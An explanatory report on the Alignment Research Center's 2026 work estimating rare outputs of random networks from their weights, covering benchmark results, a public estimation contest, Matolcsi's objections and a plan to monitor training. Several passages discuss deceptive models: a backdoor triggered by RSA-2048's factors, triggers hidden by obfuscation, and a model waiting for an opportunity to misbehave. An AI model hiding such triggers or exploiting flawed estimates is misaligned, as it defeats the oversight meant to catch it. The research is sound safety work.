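In May 2026, ARC published its first detailed results for whole networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons, which alternate layers of weights with simple functions such as ReLUs. (This is Wilson Wu, not the Gabriel Wu who worked with Hilton in 2024.) The weights are independent Gaussians with variance 2/n, as in an untrained network, and the inputs are also Gaussian.

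The estimator receives the weights of one network and has to estimate that network's average output. In the matching sampling principle, the weights are the random context c, and there is no explanation π because random weights have no structure to explain.

Running the network once takes time proportional to n², so naive Monte Carlo reaches a squared error of about ε² in time proportional to n²/ε². For a fixed number of layers, Wu and colleagues proved that, as the width grows:

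- Basic cumulant propagation reaches a squared error of O(ε²) in time O(n²/ε²), which matches sampling.
- A faster version, which stores the cumulants in a compressed form, takes time O(n/ε²), provided that ε² shrinks at least as fast as 1/n². This beats sampling by a factor of n.

The errors are averages over random weights, so the error on some networks can be much larger. The proof also covers only networks with polynomial activation functions instead of ReLUs, though Wu and colleagues believe it extends to other activation functions.

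If the algorithm tracks cumulants up to order K, its squared error is proportional to 1/nᴷ for large n. To achieve this rate, Wu and colleagues had to calculate each unit's variance exactly, as in step 3 above, instead of treating it like the small covariances. For odd K, they also tracked one extra number that summarises the cumulants of the next order. When they removed these two refinements, the error stopped shrinking as the networks got wider.

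The method becomes less accurate as the network gets deeper. Wu and colleagues conjecture that its squared error is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers. With K = 3, doubling the depth would multiply this bound by eight, whereas sampling's error doesn't grow with depth. Their measurements roughly fit the conjecture, but they haven't proved it.

### How it did in practice

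Wu and colleagues tested the algorithms on ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256 and 2 to 12 hidden layers, using five random networks for each setting. They took the average of 2³⁴ (about 17 billion) samples as the true value and compared the methods by how many arithmetic operations each used.

At width 256 with two hidden layers, the best versions needed about 1,000 times fewer operations than naive Monte Carlo to reach the same squared error. With four hidden layers, they mostly needed 10 to 100 times fewer, in places over 100 times fewer, and they beat sampling over budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. With eight hidden layers, the version that tracked fourth-order cumulants was worse than sampling. The algorithms did badly on narrow networks, where tracking more cumulants sometimes made them worse.

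Quasi-Monte Carlo, a sampling method that spreads the inputs more evenly than random draws, improved on naive Monte Carlo by a factor of 1 to 10, too little to match estimation from the weights.

The algorithms use fewer operations than sampling, but the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) reports that they often take longer to run, because nobody has optimised the code for the hardware. That seems fixable. The dependence on depth is a more serious problem, since large language models have many more than eight layers.

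To test their method on rare events, Wu and colleagues replaced the last layer of ReLUs with a threshold, so that each output was 1 if its input was above 3 and 0 otherwise. This made the average output equal to the probability of crossing the threshold. They tracked cumulants up to the third order on networks of width 256, with three layers of ReLUs before the threshold. Each estimate took about as much computation as 5,695 samples.

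With 5,695 samples, counting stops being useful at probabilities of about 1/5,695, or 1.8 × 10⁻⁴. Cumulant propagation had a relative error below 30% at probabilities a hundred times smaller, around 1.8 × 10⁻⁶. Naive Monte Carlo would need about six million samples to match that accuracy, roughly 1,100 times as many. Cumulant propagation outperformed every alternative down to probabilities of about 2 × 10⁻⁸, nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1/5,695.

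One of those alternatives was to answer zero every time, which always has a relative error of 100%. For probabilities below 1/5,695 the methods came out in this order, from best to worst:

1. Cumulant propagation.
2. Measuring the mean, variance and third cumulant at the threshold from samples, then extrapolating.
3. Measuring only the mean and variance from samples and assuming a Gaussian, much like Wu and Hilton's weakest baseline.
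4. Answering zero.
5. Naive Monte Carlo.

Sampling is worthless in this range, as the argument about answering zero predicts, but the algorithm did far better than sampling. At the smallest probabilities, however, no method did much better than answering zero. The two-input example above suggests that this is because a few cumulants can't describe a distribution very far from its centre.

These rare events are also much simpler than the ones ARC worries about. A random network's output crosses the threshold when many small contributions happen to add up. The experiment includes nothing like the specific trigger that a deceptive model would have.

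Wu and colleagues also used the estimates to train a network with 8 units per layer to imitate a random one with 16, adjusting the smaller network's weights to reduce the estimated difference between the two. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training on samples. They suggest this is because the estimates have guarantees only for random weights, and training makes the weights less random. An error in the estimate can also push the weights in the same wrong direction at every step, while sampling errors tend to cancel out. The test did not involve a rare failure, so nobody has yet shown that training on such an estimate makes rare failures less frequent.

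The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has found competitive mechanistic estimators for a few other random problems. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (2026), for example, covers the share of variable assignments that satisfy a random logical formula. To get better algorithms for deep networks, ARC set up a public contest with AIcrowd, a competition company. The contest, described in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026), offers at least $100,000 in prizes. After a warm-up round, the organisers raised the networks' depth from 8 hidden layers to 32. The best warm-up entries seem to have combined third-order cumulant propagation with learned networks that take its estimates as inputs. This is probably not mechanistic in ARC's sense, because a learned correction relies on new networks resembling the ones it was trained on.

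### From random to trained networks

ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, since every network starts out random. The inductive step would be a way to update the estimator after each step of training, and ARC expects this to be much harder.

Cumulant propagation fails on trained networks because it drops the high-order cumulants, which are small only when the weights are random. For example, training might make twenty units respond together to one rare pattern. This would hardly affect the average activations or the covariances, but it may determine whether a catastrophe can happen. The explanation π would have to specify which high-order cumulants to keep.

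In 2025, ARC reported partial progress on a very limited case, a network with one very wide hidden layer where training changes only the second layer of weights. The explanation would contain coefficients recorded during training, and the network's average output is an infinite sum built from them. ARC could add up the sum by brute force when the hidden layer was enormous, but was still looking for an efficient method for more moderate widths.

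### Matolcsi's objections

David Matolcsi, the former ARC theorist, doubts that such an estimator could ever work on a large trained model. In the third post of his series *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, he calls good low-probability estimation extremely hard and possibly impossible. His test case is to estimate the probability that ChatGPT, given a prompt of ten words drawn at random from a dictionary, replies with at least 100 words and ends with "I want to kill you".

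A text can gradually reach that ending in a huge number of unlikely ways, and he sees no way to estimate their total probability. If ChatGPT can search the web while it writes, the probability also depends on what is on the web. A sampler that concentrates on promising partial answers might be able to estimate the probability for a single prompt. A mechanistic estimator would have to deduce it from the weights, without assuming that the texts it has not examined resemble the ones it has.

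Wu and colleagues conjecture that a mechanistic method can match any estimation procedure, given enough information about how the network was trained. They call the conjecture bold and accept that it would imply someone could estimate how often one chess program beats another by reasoning about the rules and the programs' strategies, without having them play.

Another objection is that the network's weights need not contain the correlations found in real data. Suppose an analysis shows that a model behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind. In 10,000 prompts, each property appears twice. If the properties are independent, the probability of all three together is (2/10,000)³, or 8 × 10⁻¹². If they always occur together, it is 2 × 10⁻⁴, which is 25 million times higher. This is the same problem as in ARC's example of three conditions,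 except that the correlation here depends on what people write.

According to Matolcsi, ARC's usual answer is that an estimator only has to know such probabilities as well as the model does. He finds this reasonable for catching a model that plans to misbehave, since the model needs some idea of when it will have an opportunity. But accepting this standard means giving up on forecasting ordinary misbehaviour, because a model probably has no idea how often strange prompts will trigger it. He says that after a year at ARC he still couldn't explain what it means for a model to "know" a probability in this sense. If it means having a belief that the model uses in its plans, he thinks the task is to extract that belief, and that propagating distributions through the network doesn't help.

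His third worry is that the solution to a cryptographic puzzle could act as a trigger, which Xu also discussed. He takes an example from Paul Christiano, who founded ARC. RSA-2048 is a published 617-digit number, the product of two large primes that nobody has found. A model could behave well until somebody shows it the two primes, which it could check with a single multiplication.

A random guess at the primes has less than a 10⁻³⁰⁰ chance of being right, so even a perfect estimator would return a probability below 10⁻³⁰⁰ for any input distribution written in advance. Training to reduce a number that small would probably not change the model's plan, because any other contribution to the estimate would be far larger. Matolcsi says that ARC acknowledges the problem and hopes for a more sophisticated version of the method, but that nobody has proposed one.

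He is more hopeful about a modest use of these ideas. Developers could train a model against the riskiest input distributions they can find, much as Xu proposed, without claiming that the estimated failure probability is the true one. He thinks research on this with much simpler tools could be useful. But it is difficult to write a distribution that produces only realistic inputs, and training against a flawed estimate may teach the model to exploit the estimate's flaws.

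ARC researchers replied publicly to the series. One agreed that the objections about tiny estimates getting lost in the noise and about facts that come from real data were among the most serious. He argued that a general theory of heuristic arguments for neural networks would be valuable even if the specific plans failed. Matolcsi replied that such a theory could not avoid the problem of real data either, and the researcher came to agree that this was basically right for any realistic use in alignment.

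A 2026 reply said that ARC's position had become clearer and easier to refute. ARC used to think that an explanation might have to accept some facts about computation without deriving them, such as a chess queen being worth nine pawns. The danger was that it might also accept "the model tells the truth" without deriving it. ARC now aims to derive everything that happens inside a purely computational system and to take only facts about outside data as given. Matolcsi said he no longer followed ARC's work closely enough to respond.

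### Watching the training run

The plan in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* has four steps:

1. Monitor training, and detect structure as it appears in the weights.
2. Turn that structure into an explanation that improves a mechanistic estimator.
3. Use the estimator and a description of the inputs to estimate the probability of a catastrophe.
4. Train the model to lower the estimate.

The reason to watch training as well as analyse the finished model comes from cryptography. Most cryptographers believe in indistinguishability obfuscation, which ARC describes as a way to scramble any program so that no observer with a realistic amount of computing time could learn anything from its code beyond what it does when run. If a trigger could be hidden this well in a network's weights, analysing them would be no better than running the network on test inputs, and no test would find the trigger.

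Recording each piece of structure as training adds it would avoid having to unscramble it later. ARC hopes that the resulting explanation would contain every fact the model had learned, including facts that people don't know. If a model learned that some useful chemical also destroys the ozone layer, the estimator could use that fact to recognise a plan involving the chemical as catastrophic. This might also help with Xu's worry that detectors can't recognise a harm that only the stronger model understands.

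The plan works only for someone who can observe all of training. A regulator or customer who receives just the finished weights would still face obfuscation. The plan also doesn't obviously deal with the RSA-2048 trigger. Watching training might reveal that the two primes are the trigger, but any distribution written in advance would still assign them negligible probability.

### What ARC cannot yet do

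ARC has no general way to find structure in a network, write it down or use it in an estimator. Its best guess is that an explanation should work like a compressed description of the weights. For example, a small program that trains a game-playing network from scratch describes that network completely, but takes a long time to run. The explanation might therefore be a series of progressively longer and faster programs. ARC admits that many of these ideas are half-baked, because it does not fully understand even one non-trivial problem of this kind. It says it would be "a huge red flag" if it kept failing to find good toy examples.

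The other large gap is in handling real data. Nobody can deduce from a model's weights how often people ask it for homework help, so ARC would learn about the inputs from samples and use mechanistic methods only for the model. ARC considers it safe to sample the inputs because, unless somebody has tampered with them, nothing has shaped them to fool testers, as training may have done to the model.

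This works well in a simple case. Suppose the inputs are Gaussian with variance 1 and an unknown mean, and a failure is any input above 6. A tester with 10,000 samples can estimate the mean to within about 0.01, then calculate the failure probability from the Gaussian formula. If the true mean is 0, the failure probability is about 10⁻⁹ and the estimate is off by about 6%. Naive Monte Carlo with the same samples would almost certainly return zero.

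But the tester has to know that the distribution is Gaussian six standard deviations from its mean, where there are no samples to check. A different assumption about the tails made Parulekar and Liu's estimates wrong by a factor of a thousand or more. Nobody has a formula for the distribution of prompts that people send to a chatbot. ARC suggests training a model to generate realistic inputs, but says it has spent very little time on the problem.

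The post was still the newest on the Alignment Research Center's blog in autumn 2026, so the blog had no later results for trained networks. On its contest page, AIcrowd calls methods for trained networks the ultimate goal and "remarkably hard".
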